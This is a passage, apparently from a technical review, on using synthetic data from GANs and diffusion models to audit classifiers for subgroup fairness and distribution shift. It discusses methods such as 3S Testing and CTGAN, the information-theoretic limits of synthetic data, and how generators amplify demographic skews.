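Scans translated from one type to another can look real and still mislead an audit. *Non-contrast CT synthesis using patch-based cycle-consistent generative adversarial network (Cycle-GAN)* used 2,078 CT scans from 1,650 patients with COVID-19. Its CycleGAN turned scans made with a contrast dye into scans that looked as if they had been made without it. Experts trying to tell synthetic scans from real ones had a false positive rate of 67%, and they agreed with one another barely more than by chance. Yet classifiers performed worse with the synthetic scans. If an auditor used such scans to test how a model copes with a different scanning method, the translation itself could cause a drop in performance.

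A simple control would be to run each scan through the generator twice, once with its own domain as the target and once with the new domain, and compare the two outputs. StarGAN allows this because a user can request the domain an image already belongs to.

In dermatology, an auditor would like to see the same lesion on lighter and darker skin. *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) proposes using generated images to assess fairness. To train a translator between skin tones, though, researchers first need to sort real photographs by tone, and public datasets lack those labels. Researchers often estimate them with the individual typology angle, which they calculate from the lightness $L$ of the skin and its position $b$ on a scale from blue to yellow:

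$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L - 50}{b}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

A larger angle means lighter skin. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compared four ways of applying this formula to a common collection of lesion photographs and found that they disagreed strongly on patients' skin tones. A translator trained on such labels would learn a mixture of skin tone, lighting and errors in the estimates.

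Skin diseases can look different on different skin tones, which would make translation medically difficult even with perfect labels. If a translator darkens the surrounding skin but leaves the lesion unchanged, the image may not look like any real patient's. If it alters the lesion too, a dermatologist would have to check that the original diagnosis still fits.

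## Synthetic test sets for small groups and shifted populations

Many models that help people decide on loans, jobs and medical treatment use tables rather than images, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as age or income. An auditor can pick out the rows for a small group and count the model's errors, but a test set of 2,000 people may include only 20 from that group. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue that a generator trained on all 2,000 can give a better estimate of the model's accuracy on the group than the 20 real people can. This claim goes further than *Beyond Privacy*, in which van Breugel and van der Schaar described synthetic tests as a way to suggest where a model might fail.

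### Generating the rows of a table

They used the generator CTGAN, a conditional GAN for tables. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* to handle two features of tables that cause trouble for ordinary GANs. Numbers often cluster around several values, as they did in 57 of the 123 numerical columns in their eight real datasets. Categories are also often very uneven, and in 636 of 1,048 categorical columns a single value filled more than 90% of the rows. This imbalance encourages mode collapse, in which the generator drops the rare values.

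For the numbers, CTGAN fits several overlapping bell curves to each column. It then records which curve a value $x$ belongs to and where on that curve it lies:

$$\alpha = \frac{x - \eta_k}{4\phi_k}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the centre of curve $k$ and $\phi_k$ its standard deviation. If one curve for weekly working hours has its centre at 40 and a standard deviation of 2, then 43 hours becomes 0.375 on that curve.

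To handle categories, CTGAN starts each training step by picking a categorical column at random, then picks one of its values with a probability proportional to the logarithm of that value's count. Suppose a column places 9,900 people in group A and 100 in group B. Ordinary sampling would pick group B 1% of the time, but the logarithms are about 9.2 and 4.6, so CTGAN picks group B a third of the time when it uses this column. It gives the chosen value to the generator and penalizes the generator if its row does not have that value. The discriminator then compares the row with real rows that do.

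Xu and colleagues measured how much these requests matter by training classifiers on synthetic rows and testing them on real ones. Average scores fell by 17.8 percentage points when they went back to ordinary sampling, and by 36.5 points when they removed the requests altogether. Even the full version lost a lot of structure. Classifiers trained on its rows averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.469, compared with 0.743 for those trained on real rows.

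*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that CTGAN conditions on only one category at a time, which makes patterns involving several features harder to capture. An auditor who wants to test a model on Black women over 80 therefore needs a combination of features that the generator was not trained to produce on request.

HealthGAN, another GAN for tables, underrepresented a minority group when Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues used it to copy a dataset of intensive care patients in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2022). Black patients made up 9.9% of the real records but only 6.5% of the synthetic ones, while the share of White patients rose from 71.2% to 75.5%. An auditor can correct the shares by generating more records of Black patients, but that will not fix any errors in what the generator has learned about them. On a second dataset, of people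 tested for heart disease, a model trained on real records treated men and women almost equally, while models trained on HealthGAN's records were less fair to real patients.

### 3S Testing

Van Breugel and colleagues propose 3S Testing, short for "synthetic data for subgroup and shift testing". The auditor trains CTGAN on the real test set, which contains labelled records that the tested model was not trained on. The auditor then generates as many synthetic records as needed for one subgroup, runs the tested model on them and compares its predictions with the synthetic labels. To test a different population, the auditor changes the mix of synthetic records.

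The generator produces the labels as well as the features. When an auditor adds rain to a photograph of a road, the original steering angle is still correct, but a synthetic loan applicant has no real repayment history to check the label against. If the generator gives 10% of applicants the wrong label, a perfect model will seem to make errors on 10% of them.

To measure the uncertainty, the auditor trains $K$ generators on the same data from different random starting points. Each produces its own test set and its own estimate $A_k$ of the model's accuracy. The final estimate is their average, and their spread gives an interval:

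$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k - \hat\mu)^2, \qquad \text{interval} = \hat\mu \pm 2\hat\sigma$$

The interval measures only how much results vary between generators, so it doesn't reflect errors they all share. Generators with the same design and training data are likely to share some.

### Trading noise for bias

Synthetic data add no new information about the small group itself, but they can improve on the real data because the generator also learns from the other groups. For example, it can learn from all 2,000 people how income depends on education, and apply that relation to the 20 people in the small group. This makes the estimate for the small group steadier if the relation holds for them too, but wrong in a consistent direction if it does not.

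Statisticians combine these two kinds of error in the mean squared error (MSE):

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

In this formula, "bias" means the consistent error of an estimate, not unfairness. Suppose the tested model is right about 80% of the people in the group. An estimate from $n$ real people has no bias, but its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 / n$. With 20 people that is 0.008, a typical error of about 8.9 percentage points. Now suppose the synthetic estimate is 5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points depending on which real people were in the test set. Its MSE is $0.05^2 + 0.03^2 = 0.0034$, a typical error of 5.8 points, so it is more accurate than the estimate from 20 real people even though it is biased.

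With 400 real people, the real estimate's typical error falls to 2 points, and the error from a generator with the same faults would be almost three times as large. The two methods have the same typical error at about 47 people. Generating a million synthetic records instead of a thousand would barely reduce the generator's error, because the bias and most of the variance come from the generator and the real records it was trained on.

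For an audit, the direction of the bias matters as much as its size. A generator that uses majority data to help model a small group will tend to make the group look more like the majority than it is. If the tested model fails on the group because the group's members differ from everyone else, this could hide the disparity the auditor is looking for.

### Results for small groups

van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five datasets: US incomes (the Adult dataset, which FairGAN also used), Covid-19 patients in Brazil, hospital patients, bank customers and drug use. They held back a much larger set of real records to stand in for the truth. For Adult, the test set had about 2,100 people and the larger set 19,600. Across ten random test sets, the synthetic estimates were generally closer to the truth than the real ones for small groups, and they varied less from one test set to the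 next.

An appendix, *Can You Rely on Your Model?*, gives exact figures for a version in which the generator learned from the tested model's own training data, because there were more of them. These are the average errors, in percentage points, in the estimated accuracy of one type of model (gradient boosting) on five racial groups in Adult:

| Group's share of the dataset | Real test set | Synthetic test set | Both combined |
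|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 9% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 6.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 7.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

This matches the MSE calculation, which predicts that synthetic data give a better estimate than real data only when real data are scarce. On the largest group, the synthetic estimate was worse for five of the seven types of model. It was sometimes worse on the smallest groups too. For a support vector machine, the error on the last group was 4.2 points with synthetic data and 3.1 with real data.

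Small differences in the table mean little, because the "truth" is an estimate. A group with a 1% share has only about 200 people even in the larger set, so its measured accuracy could easily be 2 or 3 points off.

The results for combinations of two features, such as race and sex, are harder to interpret. The average error was 11.9 points with 3S Testing's synthetic data and 20.3 with real data. Van Breugel and colleagues left out combinations with fewer than 100 people, and chance alone should put an estimate from 100 people off by at most about 4 points on average. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain an error of 20 points. Some other difference between the test set and the larger set, or something about how the researchers made the comparison, must have contributed.

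Over 20 random splits of the data, intervals from five or ten generators contained the true accuracy more often than bootstrap intervals did, and were narrower. When a group had fewer than ten real people, the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide, and the researchers advised collecting more data. With tens of thousands of real records, the synthetic estimate was no better than the estimate from real data. Most of their other experiments used a single generator to save computing time, so those results have no such intervals.

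The appendix compares three types of generator, and CTGAN was by far the best. Its error on Adult was 0.3 points for the largest racial group and between 1 and 3 points for the three smallest, but 17.6 points for the group with a 9% share. The reported spread for that group was only 0.3, so an interval based on it would have been narrow and wrong. In the experiment with gradient boosting and six other models, the average error with real data for that group was below 8 points for every model.

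The usual quality check would not have caught this either. Van Breugel and colleagues choose a generator by measuring how far its overall output is from held-out real data, and CTGAN had the best score. A single score for the whole table can be excellent even when the synthetic data for one group is badly wrong. An auditor should at least repeat the check within each group, although the smallest groups have too few real people for it to be reliable.

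### Changing the mix of people

The second use of 3S Testing is to estimate how a model would perform in another population. The auditor chooses some features, $c$, whose distribution will change, and has the generator fill in everything else:

$$p^s(x) = p(\text{other features} \mid c)\; p^s(c)$$

Here $p^s(c)$ is the new marginal distribution of the chosen features, and $s$ is the size of the shift. The first factor comes from the source dataset and stays the same. The "other features" include the label.

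Suppose a hospital with mostly young patients wants to know how its model would do at a hospital where the average patient is older:

| Age | Average age | Share, source dataset | Share, new hospital | High blood pressure | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 40 to 59 | 50 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 70 | 20% | 50% | 60% | 20% |

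The auditor draws ages from the new shares, which raises the average age from 44 to 56. The generator then produces a patient for each age drawn, similar to patients of that age in the source dataset. The share of patients with high blood pressure rises from 26% to 41% without the auditor setting it, because the condition is more common among older people. The model's overall error rate rises from 9.5% to 14%.

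If the source dataset had enough older patients, reweighting the real records would give the same answer. A generator is useful when there are only a few, because reweighting would then make the whole estimate depend on them. The original CTGAN can condition only on categorical variables, so the auditor would have to use age bands, as in this example, or adapt the program.

An auditor who knows nothing about the new population can try a range of shifts and plot the model's accuracy against each. In Adult, accuracy fell as the average age rose. Van Breugel and colleagues checked such estimates against results from their larger set of real records. For Adult, 3S Testing was off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 5.9 for shifting the values in the real test records and 15.9 for rejection sampling, which keeps or discards real records until the mix is right. They also used rejection sampling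 from the larger set to make the "true" shifted populations, which guaranteed that the relations between features stayed the same, as the formula assumes. The experiment therefore shows that the method estimates accuracy well when those relations stay the same, but not that they do so in real populations.

Two other experiments used real populations. One moved from American to British patients with prostate cancer, and the other from Covid-19 patients in southern Brazil to patients in the north. The auditor was allowed to know the distribution of a few features in the new population. These are the average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

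| Method | US to UK | Southern to northern Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Source test set, unchanged | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| Best method using unlabelled records from the new population | 20.1 | 16.3 |

These are the strongest results for 3S Testing. It also ranked the models for British patients in the right order, which would help a hospital that only has to choose between them. Other methods were sometimes more accurate. For one type of model (AdaBoost), 3S Testing's error for British patients was 5.1 points, compared with 2.8 for rejection sampling. For a neural network in northern Brazil, 3S Testing was off by 17.8 points, more than any of the three methods that use unlabelled records. The best of those was off by 3.3 points.

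The move from the US to the UK was also easier than a real one. Van Breugel and colleagues selected patients so that exactly half in each country had died, which removed any difference in death rates between the two countries. In the full American dataset, 94% of patients survived. Both experiments measured overall accuracy, so they do not show how well the method estimates a gap between groups in a new population.

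### Relations that stay fixed

The main limit of 3S Testing is that no choice of $p^s(c)$ can reveal a change in how features predict outcomes, because the formula leaves the other factor unchanged. Van Breugel and colleagues explicitly exclude such changes. Suppose older patients at the new hospital receive a better drug, so the same age and blood pressure lead to fewer heart attacks there. A model that learned the old relation will make more false predictions, but the synthetic test set would not show this because its patients would still have heart attacks at the old rate.

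*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (2022) illustrates the difference with COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Testing it on people from another city or state changes the mix of people. The deeper problem is that the data count someone as a reoffender if they are arrested again, whether or not they committed another crime. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, the labels are biased, and exposing this takes a test set that records actual reoffending. A generator trained on arrest data would only produce more records labelled by arrest, whatever mix of people the auditor requested.

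The choice of $c$ matters even when the relations hold. Take the made-up classifier that labels a face "woman" only if the hair is long, with hair length now recorded in a table. An auditor who raised the share of women from group B would find no gap, because 1% of them would still have short hair. To find the 35-point gap, the auditor would have to change hair length within each group, using the real figures of 5% and 40%. In the experiment with British patients, too, the distribution of one feature was not enough, and the estimates improved as van Breugel and colleagues added more, up to four.

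Some researchers deliberately add bias to the data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) starts with synthetic data whose labels are correct by construction, adds a known bias, applies a bias-reduction method and compares the resulting predictions with the original labels. *FairSelect* (2026) does something similar for clinical predictions, with a separate dataset for each kind of bias. Both can represent changes that 3S Testing cannot, such as biased labels. But they only test methods against biases that someone has already thought of, so they do not show which biases exist at a particular hospital.

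### Testing methods for reducing bias

A company that finds a bias may apply a standard correction and assume it will work elsewhere. In *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues propose an "auditor", a program that tests such a correction on a grid of populations. They published a later version in 2023 as the Fairness Auditor.

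The program adjusts both the share of people in each group and how common the outcome is. It uses iterative proportional fitting, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until they add up to the requested totals. Suppose 70% of the records are White patients who survived, 10% White patients who died, 16% Black patients who survived and 4% Black patients who died. The odds of survival are 7 to 1 for White patients and 4 to 1 for Black patients, a ratio of 1.75. If the auditor requests a test set in which half the patients are Black and half of all patients died, the shares become 28.5%, 21.5%, 21.5% and 28.5%. The ratio of the odds is still 1.75, because multiplying a whole row or column by the same number does not change it.

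The program then fills each of the four cells with records. A GAN could supply them, but in these experiments Bhanot and colleagues drew real records at random, with repeats. They varied both shares from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, which made 81 populations of about 40,000 records each. They tested reweighing, a correction that gives some training records more weight, such as those of women with high incomes, to weaken the link between group and outcome. They measured the gaps between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, scored each result by the larger gap, and counted anything up to 0.1 as fair.

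On intensive care records, with race as the attribute, reweighing produced fair models in most of the populations. One exception was a population in which 70% of the patients survived and most were White. On Adult, with sex as the attribute, reweighing failed in almost every population. When men and women were equally common, it reduced the gap if between 10% and 70% of people had incomes of $50,000 or less. Outside that range, it did worse than no correction.

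These results are a good reason to retest a correction before using it in a new place. They don't show how an already trained model would perform there, because Bhanot and colleagues trained a new model for each population. When a cell is small, drawing records with replacement can also put copies of the same patient's record in both the training and test data, so the models may look more accurate, and possibly fairer, than they would be on new patients.

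### Joining two incomplete datasets

All these methods need at least one table that includes people's groups, features and correct labels. Many companies don't have one. A bank may know its customers' savings and occupations but not their race, partly because privacy law restricts collecting it. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining the bank's records with a public source, such as a census, that lists race and occupation.

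Let $y$ be the loan outcome, $v$ savings, $o$ occupation and $a$ race. The bank's table has $y$, $v$ and $o$, and the census has $o$ and $a$. Their simplest method, which does not use a GAN, combines the two through occupation:

$$p(y, v, o, a) = p(o)\; p(y, v \mid o)\; p(a \mid o)$$

The program draws an occupation, then draws savings and an outcome from the bank's customers with that occupation, and a race from the people in the census with that occupation. The auditor can then run the bank's model on these synthetic customers and compare its errors between racial groups.

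Ramineni and colleagues tested this by splitting three complete datasets in two, putting them back together and comparing the results with the originals. For a decision tree on Adult, the average gap in true and false positive rates between racial groups differed from the real one by as little as 0.003, and the gap between the sexes by as little as 0.010. On COMPAS data, the method's best version matched the racial gap to three decimal places. The results for age in a German credit dataset were less accurate. On nearly all measures, the method beat CTGAN, which was trained on the complete data but with default settings.

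The comparison was easier than an audit of a real bank would be. In one of the two splits of Adult, the shared column was "relationship", which has values such as "husband" and "wife" that often reveal a person's sex. One of the tests could also hardly distinguish a good method from one that ignored race. It measured how far the synthetic link between race and income was from the real one, where 0 is a perfect match. The method scored 0.002, while a baseline that treated all columns as unrelated scored 0.005. Because both halves came from the same people, the experiments also could not test what happens when a bank's customers differ from the population in the census.

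The formula also assumes that, among people with the same occupation, race is unrelated to savings or repayment. Suppose 60% of a bank's clerks are approved for a loan, and half of all clerks are Black. The synthetic data would show an approval rate of about 60% for both Black and White clerks. But the two tables would fit equally well with a bank that approves every White clerk and only 20% of Black clerks, or the reverse. Ramineni and colleagues suggest that future work could calculate the range of results that fit both tables. For these clerks, the gap could be anywhere from zero to 80 points in favour of either group.

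## Whether a generator can show what its training data lack

The bank's records and the census were consistent with any approval gap between zero and 80 points, and generating a million synthetic clerks from them would not narrow that range. Sceptics think every generator has this problem, because its output can contain no facts about people its training data leave out. Researchers who audit with GANs reply that they want to learn about the tested model, which they can query on any input.

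### Why synthetic data add no facts about people

A generator's output depends on its training data, its design and random numbers. A result called the data processing inequality limits what can come out of such a process. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to synthetic training data for language models. Let $X$ be the part of the world under study, $D$ the data collected from it and $Z$ the model trained on those data. If training uses only $D$ and random numbers, then

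$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Random numbers make the output more varied, but they have no connection to $X$ and so cannot raise the limit.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, proved a related theorem about estimating an unknown quantity $\theta$, such as the share of women in a population who have short hair. Let $S$ be synthetic records drawn from a generator that was trained on $D$. Once $D$ is known, the chance of drawing any particular synthetic record no longer depends on $\theta$. The probability of seeing both sets of records is therefore

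$$p_\theta(D,S) = p_\theta(D)\; q(S \mid D)$$

The second factor does not contain $\theta$, so $S$ cannot help estimate $\theta$. Dale and colleagues compare this to the bootstrap, where a million resamples of 20 patients do not amount to a study of a million patients.

The sceptics' conclusion also follows without formulas. Suppose a dataset contains no short-haired women from group B, and two possible populations differ only in what those women look like. Both could have produced the same dataset, and therefore the same generator. The faces it generates for these women will be wrong for at least one of the populations. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, use a similar argument to show that synthetic records alone cannot establish that their labels are correct. In the worst case, finding the wrong labels requires real data that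 the generator was not trained on.

### Copying a skew, or enlarging it

An ideal generator would copy its dataset's skew exactly. Several studies have found that real generators make it worse.

For *Imagining an Engineer* (2018), Jain, Manikonda and colleagues collected portraits of engineering researchers from eight American universities and from Google Scholar. They trained an early image GAN on the 13,634 portraits that showed a usable face. Fifteen online workers judged each of 60 real and 60 synthetic faces. By majority vote, the share with mostly feminine features fell from 16.67% of the real faces to 5.08% of the synthetic ones, and the share with non-white skin fell from 30.91% to 13.56%.

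These percentages come from small counts: 10 of 60 faces against 3 of 59 for gender, and 17 of 55 against 8 of 59 for skin colour. If the GAN had copied the mix perfectly, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time for gender and 4% for skin colour. The workers also agreed much less about skin colour than about gender. The study is good evidence that the GAN did not correct the skew, but weaker evidence that the GAN made the skew worse.

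Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, measured a much better generator, StyleGAN2, against FFHQ, the collection of Flickr photographs it was trained on. For an attribute that a share $p$ of the faces have, their measure of imbalance is

$$\ln 2 + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0 for an even split and about 0.69 if every face is alike. The shares below are worked out from the published scores, assuming natural logarithms:

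| Attribute | Imbalance, FFHQ | Imbalance, StyleGAN2 | Implied share, FFHQ | Implied share, StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.576 | 0.603 | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Asian | 0.279 | 0.319 | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.191 | 0.246 | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The shifts are small in percentage points, but Black faces lost more than a quarter of their already tiny share. Combinations of attributes also became more uneven. The score for age and eyeglasses rose from 0.299 to 0.408. Tan and colleagues labelled the faces with classifiers, which they assumed were reasonably accurate. If the classifiers make different errors on synthetic faces than on real ones, some of the shift comes from the labelling.

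Balancing the training data may not prevent skewed output. In *RepFair-GAN*, Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues (2022) darkened half of a set of house-number photographs and trained a GAN on the full set. About 60% of the GAN's output was dark. The two groups' gradients had diverged while the discriminator was training, and the generator produced more images from the group with the larger gradients. Kenfack and colleagues suggest that a discriminator better at judging one group gives the generator a more useful signal about the other.

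Their remedy trains the discriminator on each group in turn and caps the size of the gradient. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits on black or white backgrounds, this cut the difference between the groups from about 18% to 3%. Training failed when the cap was too low, and the skew returned when it was too high. The experiment shows that equal numbers from each group don't guarantee balanced output, but because the groups were artificial, it doesn't show how large the skew would be for faces. The skew also matters less for designs like McDuff and colleagues', which requested each group by name.

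### Tables that lose the link between sex and income

The evidence of amplification in tabular data is mixed. In *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic data*, Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey (2021) used four generators to make synthetic copies of the Adult income data. They trained a classifier on each copy, without the sex column, and counted how many people in a common test set each classifier predicted to be high earners. In that test set, 30.6% of the men and 11.3% of the women actually were high earners.

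| Training data (2021) | Men predicted to be high earners | Women predicted to be high earners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 27.7% | 9.5% | 18 points |
| CTGAN | 9.6% | 4.7% | 5 points |
| Gaussian copula | 17.3% | 4.1% | 13 points |
| CopulaGAN | 4.0% | 3.3% | 1 point |
| PATE-GAN | 62.4% | 17.8% | 45 points |

Only PATE-GAN, which adds random noise to protect people's privacy, widened the gap, and Gupta and colleagues attributed this to the noise. They recommended data with weaker correlations as a way to make models fairer. But the smaller gaps had a serious drawback, since the classifier trained on CopulaGAN's records predicted a high income for almost no one.

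A generator that weakens correlations may be more dangerous for an audit than one that enlarges a skew, because the tested model will look fairer than it is. This would happen if a model were tested on FairGAN's records.

*Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found several kinds of damage. It ran five generators 150 times each on two sets of health records, one on cardiovascular disease covering 10,000 people and one on diabetes covering 1,879. CTGAN and CopulaGAN kept roughly the right proportions of each ethnic group. DECAF, a GAN built around a causal graph, generated no records for two small groups in the cardiovascular data.

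CTGAN's synthetic records preserved the proportions of each group but not the relations between features. Alattal and colleagues trained classifiers on these records, tested them on real patients and calculated a ratio based on equalised odds, which is 1 if a group fares the same as Asian patients. With a random forest, the ratio for patients whose ethnicity was listed as "other" was 0.98 after training on real records and 0.37 after training on synthetic ones, a difference that an auditor who checked only the size of each group would have missed.

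### Newer measurements of image generators

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained BigGAN and several diffusion models on CelebA without labels or text prompts. They measured how much the frequency of each attribute shifted between real and generated faces. For the large diffusion model, the average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes that are clearly present or absent, such as hats, but at least 3.25 points for attributes on a spectrum, such as youth. Many faces lie close to the line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the images can move many of them across it. BigGAN had larger shifts than the large diffusion model, although its images scored about as well for quality.

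Zhang and colleagues describe the shifts as small, and in absolute terms they are similar to those in Tan and colleagues' data, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A drop of 0.7 percentage points hardly affects an attribute that half of all faces have, but it would cut the frequency of one that 1% have by 70%.

The same trained model can also enlarge or reduce a skew, depending on its sampling settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only these settings in diffusion models. One of them, guidance, makes images follow the request more closely. Strong guidance raised the skew above its level in the training data, and weak guidance lowered it below that level. With Stable Diffusion and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, generally rising with the number of denoising steps,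 so the share of women varied almost fourfold.

Model size has no simple effect either. Hakemi, Hassan and Akhtar (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, found that deeper models risk amplifying bias. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the large diffusion model had smaller shifts than the small one. Both findings could be right, because Zhang and colleagues made their networks wider, not deeper.

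An auditor should therefore never infer the size of a group or the strength of a correlation from a generator's output. But all these skews concern what a generator produces when nobody controls the proportions. An auditor who wants 2,500 pictures of older Black women can keep generating, editing and discarding pictures until there are 2,500.

### What a query reveals

The theorems limit what synthetic data can reveal about the population behind the training data. An audit has a different unknown, the tested model $f$. When an auditor sends it a synthetic face $\tilde{x}$, the answer $f(\tilde{x})$ comes from the tested model and not from the generator. Unless the auditor could already predict the answers,

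$$I(f;\, f(\tilde{x}_1), \dots, f(\tilde{x}_n) \mid D, \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n) > 0$$

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Li and colleagues show that a process can exceed the limit set by its data when it receives an outside signal, and in an audit the tested model's answers are such a signal. Even its answer to a picture of random dots would reveal something about $f$. A generator helps by making the inputs resemble people whom the model might have to judge.

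Synthetic pictures of short-haired women would reveal that the hypothetical classifier, which requires long hair to label a face "woman", labels them all "man". Someone must also establish that the faces are women's before counting these labels as errors. Estimating how common such faces are in the new domain still requires another source of information.

Tan and colleagues' audit of two commercial services illustrates how much depends on the labels. They generated 2,500 faces for each subgroup and asked the services for each person's gender:

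| Service (2020) | Men | Women | Black | Asian | White | With glasses | Without glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 0.81% | 4.19% | 3.50% | 0.64% | 2.28% | 0.58% | 3.40% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.71% | 2.52% | 1.62% | 0.84% | 0.44% | 0.47% | 2.36% |

The researchers could not have learned from FFHQ how Face++ would respond to these faces. But they treated the requested gender as the true one and used a classifier trained on CelebA to check that each face matched it, so an "error" in the table is a disagreement between two pieces of software. Human judges found that 1.75% of McDuff and colleagues' synthetic faces had a different apparent gender from the one requested. A similar mismatch rate here could account for many of the errors in the table.

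Tan and colleagues also blurred their synthetic faces and ran them through PULSE, a program that turns a blurred face into a sharp one. The apparent race changed for 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of White faces. A classifier again assigned the race labels, but it would have to be wrong about most of the Black faces to explain the 76-point gap between Black and White faces.

### Rare combinations

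The reply works best when the bias is absent because the data contain each attribute but rarely show them together, since a generator may be able to combine them.

Tan and colleagues used classifiers to label 50,000 random synthetic faces, then used the labels to find a latent direction for each attribute. They moved random latent points along several of these directions at once, discarded any that produced faces with the wrong attributes, and fitted a statistical model to the rest so that they could draw as many more points as they needed.

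The imbalance score fell from 0.408 to 0.008 for age and eyeglasses, and from 0.726 to 0.016 for race (Black or not), age and gender together. When the program skipped the step that moved the points and could only collect rare faces the generator already produced, the score for age and eyeglasses was 0.050. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same classifiers were used to select the faces and to score them.

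Recombination assumes that an attribute looks much the same wherever it occurs. Write $m(h,a)$ for the average latent point of women with hair length $h$ in group $a$. If there are no short-haired women from group B, latent editing in effect estimates

$$\hat{m}(\text{short},B) = m(\text{long},B) + \left[m(\text{short},A) - m(\text{long},A)\right]$$

The generator takes the change from long to short hair in group A and applies it to group B. Suppose short hair usually means a bob in group A and a close crop in group B. The generator would give women in group B bobs. The audit would still catch a classifier that needs long hair, because that classifier would fail on bobs too, but it would pass a classifier that fails only on close crops. Generating more faces would not reveal the mistake, because it lies in the difference between $\hat{m}$ and the true $m(\text{short},B)$, and the data contain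 no information about that difference.

### Small groups

When a dataset contains only a few cases from a group, a generator can make new ones that lie between the real cases or follow patterns learned from other groups. 3S Testing relies on this principle. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) applies it to chest CT scans, using a generative model to add synthetic scans to subgroups too small to test reliably.

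As with 3S Testing, using synthetic data reduces random error but adds some systematic error. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for time series. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) adds that confidence intervals are badly wrong when analysts treat synthetic records as real.

Researchers can also fool themselves when they check interpolated cases. The standard technique, SMOTE, creates a record on the line between two real records from the rare class:

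$$\tilde{x} = x_i + \lambda(x_j - x_i), \quad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The usual way to check a synthetic rare-class record is to see whether the nearest real record also belongs to the rare class. It often does, because the nearest record is often $x_i$ or $x_j$, the real records from which the synthetic one was generated. Hassanat and colleagues instead split the real data in half, generated synthetic records from one half and checked them against the other. They compared 91 methods, mostly variants of SMOTE, on three medical datasets. On these datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of the methods passed the usual check, and none passed the stricter one.

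The synthetic patients may still have been realistic. Hassanat and colleagues count a record as invalid if people with those features more often belong to the common class, and by that standard 18% to 84% of real records from the rare class were invalid too. Their rare class was also an outcome, such as disease or fraud, not a demographic group. Auditors should keep some real members of a group out of the generator's training data and use them to test its output. If the group has only 20 members, an even split leaves ten for training and ten for testing, which may be too few for either.

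### Missing groups and changed relations

The sceptics are right about extrapolation, the attempt to go beyond anything in the data. If every man and woman in the dataset has long hair, no direction in the latent space has been fitted to hair length. A generator might still produce an image with short hair by accident, but nothing in its training would make that image resemble a real person. In Alattal and colleagues' experiments, all five generators produced numerical values almost entirely within the range of the real data, and on the cardiovascular data all but one did not cover the full range.

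A generator also cannot show relations that differ from those in its training data, such as the effect of the better drug that 3S Testing would miss. *FairSelect* avoids this problem by writing the relations by hand. It gives each synthetic patient a hidden level of severity and uses formulas to turn this into features and outcomes. In some datasets, the features predict the outcome differently in different groups. In others, one group's measurements are shifted, as a faulty instrument might shift them.

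### Bringing in what is missing

A generator is limited by all the data it was trained on, which may be much broader than the tested model's training data. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that classifiers trained on synthetic data should do no better than those trained on the real data used to produce it, unless the generator has also learned from another dataset. A company may have trained its face classifier on no pictures of short-haired women from group B, but a generator trained on millions of pictures from the web has probably learned from some.

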